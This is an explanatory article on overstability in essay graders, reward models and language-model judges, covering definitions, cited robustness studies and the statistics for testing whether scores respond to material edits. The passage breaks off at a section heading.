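# Overstability: when learned scoring models ignore changes in content

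## What does it mean for a scoring model to be overstable?

A scoring model is a model trained to give text a grade, a reward or a verdict. Schools and testing agencies use scoring models to mark essays, and AI developers use them to train chatbots and compare the chatbots' answers. A scoring model is overstable when a change to the text should change the score but barely does. The term comes from research on reading comprehension systems, which answer questions about a passage. Researchers studying automated essay grading adopted it, and studies of models that score AI-written answers now describe the same failure, often under other names.

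Suppose a reading test asks whether a dam helped the farmers downstream, and a pupil writes, "The dam helped the farmers because it held back the spring floods." The passage supports this, and the teacher gives it 3 points out of 3. One edited version misspells two words: "The dam helpt the farmers becuase it held back the spring floods." Another replaces "helped" with "ruined". If the teacher is marking comprehension, the misspelled answer should still get 3, but the reversed one should lose most of its points because the claim is now false and the reason no longer supports it. A grading program that gives all three versions a 3 is right to ignore the misspellings but wrong to ignore the reversal, and testing it with misspellings alone would not reveal the error.

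The rubric is the set of written criteria for marking. An edit is neutral if qualified people applying the rubric would give the text the same score before and after it, and material if their score would change. A "scorer" is any trained model that grades, rewards or judges text.

### What a scorer receives, and how people check it

An essay grader takes a student's text and returns a number on the exam's scale. Much of the research uses one public collection, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) data. It holds high-school students' answers to eight questions, with two human grades for each answer, on scales from 0–3 for some questions to 0–60 for another. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple modern grader. It splits the essay into tokens (words and pieces of words) and runs them through BERT,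 a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers. The grader then pools those lists into one and maps the result to a score. Training minimises the squared difference between that score and the human grade.

A reward model takes a prompt (what a user asked a chatbot) and an answer, and returns one number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked one answer as better, until the better answer tends to get the higher number. They then use the reward model to pick the best of several answers or to train another model. The number has no natural scale, so a reward of 4.1 means little unless one knows the rewards for other answers to the same prompt.

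A language-model judge is a general language model instructed to grade or compare texts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies judges on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote the criteria. The judge receives the conversation, one candidate response and one criterion, and returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, a patient's blood pressure is still 145/95 despite daily medication. The response suggests adding 12.5 mg of hydrochlorothiazide, and the criterion asks for a standard second-line class of drug at the correct starting dose. Changing 12.5 to 125 is a material edit for this criterion, so the verdict should change from 1 to 0.

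Developers normally check a scorer against human judgement on texts that nobody has edited. Where the data are pairs, they count how often the scorer prefers the answer that people preferred. Where the data are grades, they use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely machine and human grades follow a straight line, or quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual measure in essay grading. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, give it for a scale with $N$ possible grades as

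$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays to which the human gave grade $i$ and the machine gave grade $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected in that cell if the two sets of grades were unrelated but each grade came up as often as it did in each set. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for disagreement. On a 0–3 scale it is 1/9 for a difference of one point, 4/9 for two points, and 1 for three. Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

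Correlation and QWK can differ a good deal. Suppose a teacher spreads her grades evenly over 0, 1 and 2, and a program always gives one point more. The correlation is 1, but QWK is only 4/7, or about 0.57, because every grade is off by a point. On the ASAP data, the scoring models that Singla and colleagues examined reach an average QWK between 0.74 and 0.78.

An overstable model can still have a high QWK or a high correlation. In ordinary essays, good content tends to come with length, vocabulary and tidy sentences, so a grader that responds only to those three features can still agree well with teachers. The test set contains no good essays whose claims have been reversed while everything else stayed the same. Kabra and colleagues add that a single agreement figure combines every dimension of writing and doesn't show whether a grader's errors come from reacting too much or too little.

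### The definition

Write $f(x)$ for the score that a scorer gives to an input $x$, and $h(x)$ for the score that qualified raters give it under the rubric. Let $x'$ be an edited version of $x$. The scorer is overstable on this pair if

$$|h(x') - h(x)| \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{with } \varepsilon \text{ much smaller than } \delta.$$

In the dam example, the raters might lower their score from 3 to 0 when the answer is reversed, while the program lowers its score only from 2.9 to 2.8. With $\delta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the program is overstable on that edit. If its score had fallen to 1.9, the program would have responded too weakly but would not be overstable, because the definition is meant to exclude weak responses. A tester who wants to count weak responses should report their size.

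The tester chooses the two thresholds, which have to be on the same scale. This is easy for grades, but for a reward model the tester has to construct the scale, for instance from the usual gap between the rewards of good and poor answers to the same prompt. The noise floor is how much a scorer's output varies when the identical input is scored again. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to be at least that large, because a change within the noise is no evidence of a response. A judge that returns only 1 or 0 is overstable when its verdict should have flipped but did not.

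$h$ is harder to determine. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gives the fullest formal treatment for language-model judges, requires that people establish which edits change the correct verdict, with annotator agreement of at least 0.75. If a model decided this, the experiment would only test a model against itself.

Studies of essay grading often use a looser definition. Singla and colleagues call a grader overstable when large changes in an essay's content produce little change in its score, and Kumar, Parekh and colleagues (2023) keep that wording in the journal version. The two definitions will usually agree when an essay is extensively damaged, since raters mark down an essay that has lost a third of its sentences. They differ on small edits, such as replacing "helped" with "ruined". Chen and colleagues point out that changing a two-word quantifier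 can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it unchanged. The size of an edit is at best a rough guide to whether it matters, so the definition here relies on the raters instead.

Two kinds of edit and two possible reactions make four cells:

| | Score stays within $\varepsilon$ | Score moves by more than $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral edit** | Correct | Oversensitivity |
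| **Material edit** | Overstability | Correct if it moves the right way; otherwise a wrong-direction response |

Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two cells in the left column apart. In the everyday sense, a model is robust if its score holds steady when the text changes, whether that steadiness is a virtue or a failure.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, consider the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. No neutral edit can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust in one sense, but it is useless. Similarly, a grader that gives every essay a 3 would pass any robustness test whose only edits are misspellings.

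Chen and colleagues turn the rows of the table into two rates. $S$ is the probability that a judge's verdict stays the same after a neutral edit, and $R$ is the probability that it changes after a material one. Overstability, for verdicts, is a low $R$. They prove that neither rate constrains the other by constructing an artificial judge that keeps its verdict with probability $s$ after neutral edits and reverses it with probability $r$ after material ones, where $s$ and $r$ can take any values. The proof rules out a logical link between the rates but doesn't show how they are related in the scorers that people actually build. A long record of passing neutral-edit tests is therefore no evidence about $R$. Nor does a high $R$ imply a high $S$, because a judge that flips at random after any edit will score well on $R$, so Chen and colleagues refuse to report $R$ without $S$.

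A single scorer can also fail in both ways on different edits. Singla and colleagues state in the title of their paper that essay graders have both problems.

### The same unchanged score can be right or wrong

If the teacher in the dam example marked only spelling, the misspelled version should lose points, and the version with "ruined" should keep all 3, since every word in it is spelled correctly. The program that returned 3 for everything would still return 3 for both, but that score would now be wrong for the misspelled version and right for the one with "ruined", the reverse of the result under the original rubric. Chen and colleagues make the same observation about tone. Changing a text's register doesn't matter when the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence, but it matters when the criterion is tone.

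On real exams, reversing an essay's thesis doesn't always justify a lower grade. One ASAP question asks students whether libraries should take offensive books off the shelves. Students may argue either side, so an essay that consistently defends removal can earn the same grade as one that consistently opposes it. But if a tester reverses only the opening claim and leaves the supporting paragraphs unchanged, the essay contradicts itself and should score lower under a rubric that rewards coherent argument. A tester who expects every reversal to lower the grade would mistake some correct grading for overstability.

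A language-model judge takes the rubric as part of its input, so a tester can hold the scored text fixed and edit the rubric. Bagaria and colleagues reverse the meaning of a criterion, so a response that satisfied the original should fail the reversed version. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies the idea to judges that label content safe or unsafe under a written policy. Verdicts should change when the policy's threshold moves from strict to lenient, but not when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning.

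When a policy is made stricter or more lenient, a judge should change its verdict only on items that fall between the two thresholds. Content that breaks even the more lenient policy is unsafe under both, so an unchanged verdict on it is correct. The share of verdicts that change across a whole test set therefore cannot show how overstable a judge is unless it is known how many should have changed.

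### Scores that move the wrong way

Kabra and colleagues use "overstable" more broadly than the definition above. They altered essays in ways that human raters always marked down, and called graders overstable if their scores barely changed or went up. On average, scores went up when the researchers added material unrelated to the question.

Overstability is different from raising a score that should fall. Suppose someone pads the dam answer with two lines of song lyrics. Raters take a point off, one program leaves its score unchanged, and another adds a point. The first program is overstable on this edit. The second responds to something in the lyrics, perhaps only their length, but in the wrong direction. A pupil who discovers this has a reason to add lyrics to every answer. The remedies may also differ, since the first program has to become sensitive to the padding and the second has to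 stop rewarding it.

An average score change can make a grader look overstable when it isn't. If padding raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the mean change is zero even though every essay's score moved. Kabra and colleagues' metrics count rising and falling scores separately, which lets readers avoid this mistake.

A similar mixture occurs in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020). Welbl, Minervini and colleagues look for altered questions that the passage no longer answers but to which a model still gives its old answer, with a higher probability than before. Whether this is overstability depends on the output of interest, because the answer stays the same while its probability moves in the wrong direction.

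### Where the word comes from

An overstable model treats sentences that look alike as the same, even when they mean different things. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, contrasted this with oversensitivity, which adversarial examples reveal in image models. Someone alters a few pixels, a person sees the same picture, and the model changes its label from, say, a bus to an ostrich. Jia and Liang argued that text presents the opposite danger, since changing a single word can change what a sentence means. They compared "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which look alike but state different things.

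Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, extended both terms to chat systems. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits include paraphrasing and swapping neighbouring words. Their "Should-Change" edits include replacing a word with its antonym, such as "install" with "uninstall", and adding a negation. A system that offers coffee in response to both "I want some coffee" and "I don't want some coffee" is overstable.

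Researchers working on images developed the same idea separately. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define a change to an input as "semantic" if an oracle, such as a human decision-maker, would classify the result differently, and as "nuisance" if not. These categories closely resemble material and neutral edits, with class labels in place of grades. They call it "excessive invariance" when a network's output stays fixed under semantic changes. Welbl and colleagues call the failure "undersensitivity", and Chen and colleagues call a judge with high $S$ and low $R$ "insensitive". All these terms describe a failure to react when the correct output has changed, but the image definition requires identical outputs, while the essay-grading papers allow a small change in score.

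An overstable model gives the same output even when a person can plainly see that the input has changed. This is the reverse of the familiar adversarial example, where the output changes although a person sees no difference that matters. When Kabra and colleagues checked with their raters, all of them could tell the altered essays from the originals. The failure doesn't require an attacker, since students write the wrong verb and chatbots misplace decimal points by accident.

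To demonstrate overstability, Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to a passage. The correct answer stayed the same, but the systems' answers changed. This is oversensitivity by the table above, and Welbl and colleagues list the experiment with work on oversensitivity. Jia and Liang treated it as overstability because, on their account, the systems failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

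Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) explain how both readings can hold. The same misclassified input can be produced by editing different originals. If the original has the same correct label as the edited input, the model's output changed when it should not have. If the original has a different correct label, the output stayed the same when it should have changed. Whether an error counts as overstability therefore depends on which original the tester compares with the edited text.

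## How can you tell whether a scorer ignores content?

To test for overstability, a tester edits a text and compares how much the scorer changes its score with how much qualified people change theirs. A careless test can make a good scorer look overstable, or the reverse, so a sound one has six steps:

1. Choose one quality that the rubric rewards, such as whether a claim agrees with the passage.
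2. Take real texts and write material edits that damage or improve that quality. Write neutral edits of about the same size as controls.
3. Have several qualified people score the originals and the edited versions without knowing which is which. Drop any material edit that leaves their score unchanged and any neutral edit that changes it.
4. Submit some texts to the scorer several times without changing them, to measure its noise floor.
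5. Score all the pairs.
6. Compare the scorer's changes with the raters' changes, pair by pair.

In the dam example, the edit replaces "helped" with "ruined". A suitable control is "Because it held back the spring floods, the dam helped the farmers", which rearranges the sentence but keeps the claim. If a grader takes a point off for both, the deduction is probably due to the change to the sentence rather than the false claim.

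### Writing the edits

Researchers tested language models with edited pairs before they tested language-model judges this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the idea from software testing for a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests use edits that should leave the output alone, such as changing the place name in a tweet about an airline. Its directional expectation tests use edits with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame." to the tweet. Neither test needs a correct label for the original, because the tester only compares two outputs. Google's commercial sentiment model failed the place-name test in 20.8% of cases. When the researchers added negative phrases, its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

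The tweet test catches scores that move in the wrong direction, but not overstability. A model fails only if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1, so it passes if its score doesn't change in response to "You are lame." To catch overstability, the tester has to require a minimum change or a particular new answer.

CheckList tests this on models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. Replacing "Donald Trump" with "John Green" in only one of the questions should mean the pair no longer counts as duplicates. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, still called such pairs duplicates in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases. Changing the same name in both questions should make no difference, and it changed the models' answers less often, in 11.8% and 9.4% of cases.

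Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts write material edits by hand. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test item, most of them with a different correct answer. One item pairs the question of whether pupils should wear uniforms with the view that uniforms emphasise social divisions, which counts as "against". Changing "worn" to "banned" in the question turns the same view into "for". A model is consistent on an item $x$ only if its answer $\hat{y}$ is right for every member of the contrast set $C(x)$:

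$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for all } (x', y') \in C(x).$$

On ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original test items, by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, about a person-week of work produced roughly 1,000 items. Gardner and colleagues advise against automating these edits, because a program that can reliably change the correct answer usually has to be able to do the task itself. They also advise editors not to watch a model's outputs while they work, because this would bias the edits towards that model's particular weaknesses. They warn that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning that failing one reveals a defect, but a model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody wrote.

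For essays, Kabra and colleagues use four operations:

- **Add:** insert encyclopedia sentences, song lyrics, true or false facts, or repeated sentences from the essay itself.
- **Delete:** remove the opening, the ending or random sentences.
- **Modify:** introduce grammatical errors, swap words for synonyms or shuffle the sentences.
- **Generate:** replace the essay with nonsense from BABEL, a program that builds an impressive-sounding essay from three keywords.

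They also vary where the edit falls (start, middle or end) and how much of the essay it changes, from 10% to 25% of its length. This lets a tester see whether the score falls further as more of the essay is changed.

Adding or deleting text also changes an essay's length. If a grader rewards length, it may give an essay a lower score after its conclusion is removed simply because the essay is shorter. Shuffling sentences avoids this problem because it keeps every word. A good control for a deletion is to remove an equally long passage that only repeats earlier points. A BABEL essay has no original to compare it with, so it can test whether a grade is reasonable but not whether the grade changes with the content.

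### Checking that the edits worked

Replacing words with synonyms can be a neutral edit or a material one. CheckList treats replacing a word with a suitable synonym as neutral. Kabra and colleagues replaced words at random with synonyms from a dictionary, which turned "a happy man" into "a grinning man" and "a simple life" into "a bare life". Their raters gave such essays lower scores. A tester who assumed that synonyms never matter would have mistaken a correct drop in score for oversensitivity.

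Edits written by language models need checking too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for testing language-model judges. One model writes the edits, another checks them, and people can then accept, correct or reject each one. On three collections, the reviewers accepted every edit as written. The fourth, AgentHarm, consists of transcripts of AI agents responding to harmful requests over many steps, and the edits were meant to make the agent break the rubric. Reviewers corrected 14 of the 16 transcripts, mainly because the safety training of the model writing them interfered. Without these corrections, a judge might have seemed to ignore violations when the transcripts contained none.

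What raters know about an essay can also affect the score they give it. Kabra and colleagues told their raters the original essay's score before asking them to score the altered one. This makes the two scores easy to compare, but it may have suggested that the second should be lower. Blind marking in random order avoids this.

### Measuring the noise floor

Developers often set a model's "temperature" to zero to reduce the noise. This makes the model choose its most likely output each time, but some variation can remain. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges, 24 of them at temperature zero, on four tasks. Judges gave the same verdict on an identical prompt between 63% and 100% of the time, depending on the judge and task.

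*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested three changes that should not affect a verdict: asking again, adding a random string of 64 characters to the instructions, and reversing the order of two arguments. Nine advanced models changed an average of between 2% and 9% of their verdicts across the three tests. The researchers picked items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so clearer items might give lower figures. A tester should measure the noise floor on the texts used in the test rather than take it from another study.

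Ignoring the noise floor can lead to false conclusions. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in wording. On PERSUADE, a collection of student essays that judges score from 1 to 6, the average pass rates on three formatting tests were 35%, 40% and 52.5%. But when the researchers resubmitted essays unchanged, the pass rate was only 37.5%. The judges may have failed the formatting tests because they were unreliable on those essays anyway.

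Subtracting the noise does not always solve the problem. To measure the effect of rewording a judge's instructions, Bellibatlu and colleagues took how often the judge agrees with itself on identical prompts and subtracted how often it agrees with itself on reworded ones. When they ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku through agent software instead of querying it directly, its agreement on identical prompts about the coherence of summaries fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The apparent effect of rewording fell too, from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points. Haiku had become less stable, but the subtraction made it look less sensitive to wording because its agreement on identical prompts was already low. The researchers don't interpret a result when that agreement is below 90%.

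### Comparing the two sets of changes

For each pair $i = 1, \dots, N$, let $d_i = f(x_i') - f(x_i)$ be the change in the scorer's score and $r_i = h(x_i') - h(x_i)$ the change in the raters' score. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the one from the definition of overstability. Each measure leaves something out, so no single one is enough.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share raised and share lowered | $p_+ = N_+/N$ and $p_- = N_-/N$, where $N_+$ counts pairs with $d_i > \varepsilon$ and $N_-$ pairs with $d_i < -\varepsilon$ | How far the scores moved |
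| Mean change in each group | $m_+ = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{d_i > \varepsilon} d_i$ and $m_- = \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{d_i < -\varepsilon} d_i$ | How many scores moved |
| Verdict-flip rate | $F = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : v(x_i') \neq v(x_i)\}$, where $v$ is the verdict | Changes too small to alter the verdict |
| Rank correlation | $\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(d_i), \mathrm{rank}(r_i)\big)$ | Whether the changes are large enough |
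| Slope against severity | $b = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(d_i - \bar{d})}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$, where $s_i$ is the severity of the edit | Responses that don't follow a straight line |
| Material minus neutral effect | $A = \bar{d}_{\text{material}} - \bar{d}_{\text{neutral}}$ | Rises and falls that cancel out |
| Response ratio | $g = \bar{d}\,/\,\bar{r}$ | Rises and falls that cancel out |

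Kabra and colleagues report versions of the first two measures, along with the standard deviation of the changes, but they divide both the total rise and the total fall by the number of all essays. A small average rise can therefore mean that many scores rose slightly or that a few rose a lot. You need the share of essays whose scores rose to tell which.

In an invented example, a tester makes material edits to ten essays, each marked out of 10. The raters take off between 1 and 3 points per essay, 2.0 on average. The noise floor is 0.05, and the tester sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.3. Grader A changes none of its scores. Grader B raises five scores by 1.5 points and lowers the other five by 1.5, with no relation to how much the raters took off. Grader C takes off exactly a tenth of what the raters did.

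| Invented results | Raters | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Share raised by more than 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Share lowered by more than 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Mean rise and mean fall in those groups | no rises; −2.0 | no rises or falls | +1.5; −1.5 | no rises or falls |
| Rank correlation with raters | – | undefined | 0 | 1 |
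| Response ratio | – | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Graders A and B have the same mean change, but A is overstable on every essay and B isn't overstable on any. B's score moves in the wrong direction on half of the essays, and its falls on the other half don't track the damage. Grader C has a perfect rank correlation, and the fall in its scores would pass a significance test. It is still overstable on all ten essays, because none of its scores moved by more than 0.3, while the raters took at least a point off every essay.

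The tester would also need to know how neutral edits change grader C's scores. If they too lower the scores by 0.2 points on average, then $A$ is zero, and the apparent slight response to content may be a response to editing of any kind.

Verdict-flip rates depend on where the cutoff between verdicts lies. If the pass mark is 6, a fall from 6.1 to 5.9 changes the verdict, but a fall from 8.9 to 6.1 does not. For judges that use a 1–5 scale, *Jagged Judges* counts a change only if the score moves by at least two points. This rule is sensible for screening out minor drift after neutral edits, but with material edits it would count a justified fall from 4 to 3 as no response.

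### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show invariance

An ordinary significance test assumes that the edit has no effect and checks whether the data contradict that. If they don't, the edit may have had no effect, or the test may have been too small to detect one. Suppose 25 edited essays lose 0.5 points on average, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval, about −1.3 to +0.3, includes zero, so the loss isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of more than a point.

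Such a test can miss small effects. With a 5% significance threshold, the smallest true effect that it has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 1.1 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this power calculation for every judge and task. When the measured effect is smaller than this minimum, they call the result uninformative rather than null. They did so for 36 of their 87 interpretable results. An earlier version of their study, with three judges from one company, reported that rewording made no meaningful difference to judgements of factual accuracy. With 24 judges, the average loss of agreement was 5.7 percentage points, well above the 2 points that they treat as the smallest loss that matters.

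An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The tester first sets a margin $\Delta$, the largest average change that would be too small to matter, and then assumes that the true change is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\mu| \ge \Delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\mu| < \Delta.$$

The tester runs two one-sided tests, one against $-\Delta$ and one against $+\Delta$. At the 5% level, the change counts as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. With a margin of 0.3, the result from the 25 essays does not meet this criterion. If the tester collects 1,000 essays and finds a mean change of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.063, the interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.05, so the change counts as negligible.

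Even then, the test shows only that the *average* hardly moved. A standard error of 0.063 with 1,000 essays implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, so individual scores change a lot. Grader B would also pass, given enough essays. To show that individual scores are stable, the tester should find the share of pairs with $|d_i| \le \varepsilon$. If 190 of 200 pairs are within the tolerance, the tester can be 95% confident that the true share is at least about 92%. A share that high is evidence of stability if the edits were neutral, and of overstability if they were material.

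### Why consistency tests alone mislead

The grader that gives every essay a 3 would pass any consistency test, however many kinds of neutral edit it included.

JudgeSense shows the problem clearly because it deliberately measures consistency alone. Bellibatlu and colleagues give a judge 880 items, each with two versions of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The score is the share of items on which the judge's two decisions match:

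$$\mathrm{JSS} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(p,p') \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,j(p) = j(p')\,\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of instruction pairs and $j(p)$ is the judge's decision. A judge that is wrong about every item in the same way under both wordings scores a perfect 1.0. The researchers intend this and report accuracy separately.

In the earlier version of the benchmark, the correct answer came first in every item that compared two answers, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score as well as a perfect judge on those items. Most of the judges scored exactly 1.0 on consistency. The new version presents each pair in both orders, so a judge that always chooses the first answer gets half of the comparisons wrong.

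A fixed answer can also come close to good judges on accuracy. One JudgeSense task is to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Giving every summary a 4 would match the human rating 34.8% of the time. The best of the 25 judges matched it 45.2% of the time, and only six exceeded 40%. A program that gave every summary a 4 without reading it would also be perfectly consistent, but a material edit would show that it ignores content, because the score would stay the same.

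The Judge Reliability Harness includes such edits in its label-flip test, in which a model rewrites a response to clearly break the rubric (or otherwise change the correct label) while keeping the topic and overall structure. Its other tests change the layout, paraphrase the text, make it longer or shorter, or repeat it unchanged. Dev and colleagues ran four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on FORTRESS, which covers requests that could threaten national security or public safety. The judges passed between 72.5% and 82.5% of the layout tests on average but only 50% of the label flips, so the layout tests alone would have made them look much more reliable.

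The result doesn't hold on HarmBench, another collection of responses to harmful requests, where the judges passed 63% of label flips and between 50% and 62% of the layout tests. The samples are also small. FORTRESS had ten items per test, and a judge that passes five of them has a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%.

The label-flip figure is harder to interpret because the harness passes a judge whenever its verdict on the rewritten response matches the intended label. Suppose a judge wrongly calls a safe response unsafe. If the response is then rewritten to be unsafe and the judge calls it unsafe again, the judge passes even though its verdict hasn't changed. If the judge instead switches to "safe", it fails even though it reacted to the edit. To measure overstability, a tester should start with the originals that the judge got right and count how many verdicts stay the same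 after the rewrite.

A judge inclined to condemn everything will look sensitive to content if testers only make texts worse. The AgentHarm transcripts let the researchers edit in both directions. Claude Opus 4.5, which they used there in place of Sonnet, passed the test on 15 of 16 transcripts edited to comply with the rubric but only 11 of 16 edited to violate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the violations, with 14 passes, compared with 12 on the compliant transcripts.

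### Replacing edits with noise

Writing and checking material edits takes time. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) propose a quicker test that damages the input at random, by increasing amounts. They reason that a judge that relies on its input should become less accurate as the input gets worse. If its accuracy doesn't fall, they treat that as a warning against using the judge for the task.

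The experiments tested GPT-5-mini on classification and prediction, not grading. Most tasks came from a public repository of tables, where the model read a row of measurements and predicted a category or a number. In four others, it classified text by sentiment. Each prompt included 20 solved examples.

For tables, the researchers added random noise to the numeric columns. If a column has variance $\sigma_j^2$, the noise has variance

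$$\sigma_j^2 \times 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/10},$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 decibels the noise has a hundredth of the column's own variance, and at 0 decibels it has as much variance as the column itself. In one version the noise in each column was independent, and in the other it followed the correlations between the columns. For text, each word had a chance of vanishing or acquiring a typing error, and the chance rose with severity.

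They ran every noise level five times and fitted a straight line,

$$P_{k,r} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n_k + e_{k,r},$$

where $P_{k,r}$ is performance in repetition $r$ at noise level $k$, $n_k$ is the severity of the noise, and $e_{k,r}$ is random error. Performance means accuracy for categories, and for numbers the share of variance that the predictions explain. A one-sided $t$-test, which divides the estimated slope by its standard error, then checks whether $\beta_1$ is below zero. If it is, at the 5% level, the task counts as "sensitive".

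Performance fell significantly in 49 of the 138 classification tasks with tables (35.5%), in 5 of the 21 tasks with numeric predictions (23.8%) and in all four text tasks. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that on many tables the model may be using shortcuts or memorised associations instead of the tables' values.

At least some of these results have a simpler explanation, which is that a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. With two equally common categories, guessing is right 50% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time can therefore fall by 45 points, but one that is right 52% of the time can fall by only 2, and five repetitions may not detect a drop that small.

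The researchers compared accuracy on undamaged data for 124 of the classification datasets. The median was 69.1% for the sensitive datasets and 61.8% for the others. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that insensitivity goes with weak or brittle use of the data, but the same pattern would appear if accuracy on those datasets was already too close to guessing to fall much. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to +18.6 points, so there may be no difference. The medians also don't show how close the model was to guessing, since 61.8% is poor with two balanced categories and good with ten.

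Khomiakov and Frellsen themselves mention guessing when they compare two text tasks. Accuracy fell less on IMDB film reviews, where guessing between two categories gives 50%, than on Yelp reviews, where guessing among five gives 20%. They don't extend the argument to the tables, though their breakdown by number of categories gives it some support. The noise had a significant effect in 30% of the two-category tasks and in 54.5% of those with six to ten categories, where guessing is less accurate. The share falls to a third for tasks with more than ten categories, but there are only 12 of those.

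The limit on prompt length may explain other cases of insensitivity. The model saw at most ten columns of any table. Of the 48 classification datasets with ten columns or fewer, 23 were sensitive, compared with only 1 of the 17 with more than fifty columns. If the useful columns never reached the prompt, the noise had little useful information to remove. The researchers mention this possibility.

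The counts are approximate. A dataset could count as sensitive under either kind of noise, which gave it two chances of a false positive. Some labels are also inconsistent with the published test results. One dataset on superconductors is labeled sensitive to both kinds of noise despite $p$-values of about 0.20, while one on spinal disorders is labeled insensitive despite a $p$-value of 0.008 for independent noise.

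More fundamentally, steady accuracy doesn't mean steady answers. A model that guesses between two categories could change half its answers when the noise arrives and still be right half the time. The slope test would label the task insensitive, yet the model would be anything but overstable. A tester can avoid this by reporting the verdict-flip rate alongside accuracy. It would also help to keep only the tasks on which the model clearly beats a fixed answer, and to report the share of its advantage that the noise removes:

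$$\frac{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{fixed}}}.$$

One could also run an ordinary statistical classifier on the same damaged rows. If it stays accurate too, the noise probably left enough information in the table to make the predictions.

The text results show that GPT-5-mini depends on legible words, but not that it would detect a change from "helped" to "ruined". Mild typing errors are neutral edits if a reader can still recover the meaning, so some of the loss in accuracy may be oversensitivity. The noise test is therefore useful as a warning that takes little effort to run, but it can't replace edits that people have confirmed as material.

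### When an unchanged score has an innocent cause

A result can stay unchanged even when the scorer doesn't ignore content. The scorer may already be close to guessing, the edit may have failed, as in the faulty AgentHarm transcripts, or the content may be redundant. If an essay states its thesis in the first paragraph and again in the last, deleting the first statement may barely lower the score it deserves under the rubric. Redundancy may also help explain why noise did less harm on IMDB than on SST-2, another two-category set of film-review texts. The line fitted to SST-2 fell twice as steeply, although guessing gives 50% on both. IMDB reviews are long and usually contain several clues to the verdict, while SST-2 consists of short extracts in which one damaged word can remove the only clue. Blind marking catches failed edits and redundancy, because the raters' scores won't change either.

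A scorer's scale can hide its response to an edit, and raters can't reveal this problem. Suppose a grader calculates 2.4 for an essay and 1.6 for the edited version, then rounds both to 2. Where possible, the tester should record the score before rounding. When Bellibatlu and colleagues converted coherence ratings from five points to two categories, "high" and "low", the measured effect of rewording shrank by 59%, although the judges' underlying answers were the same.

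A test can also be uninformative when the scorer puts the original essay at either end of the scale. Suppose raters give an essay 4 out of 10 and its edited version 1, while the scorer gives both 0. The scorer was wrong about the original, but its score could not go any lower, so the pair can't show whether the scorer responds to the edit. The same problem arises when an edit improves an essay that the scorer already gave full marks. Testers can avoid both problems by choosing originals that the scorer places near the middle of its scale.

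## What happened when essay and short-answer graders were tested?

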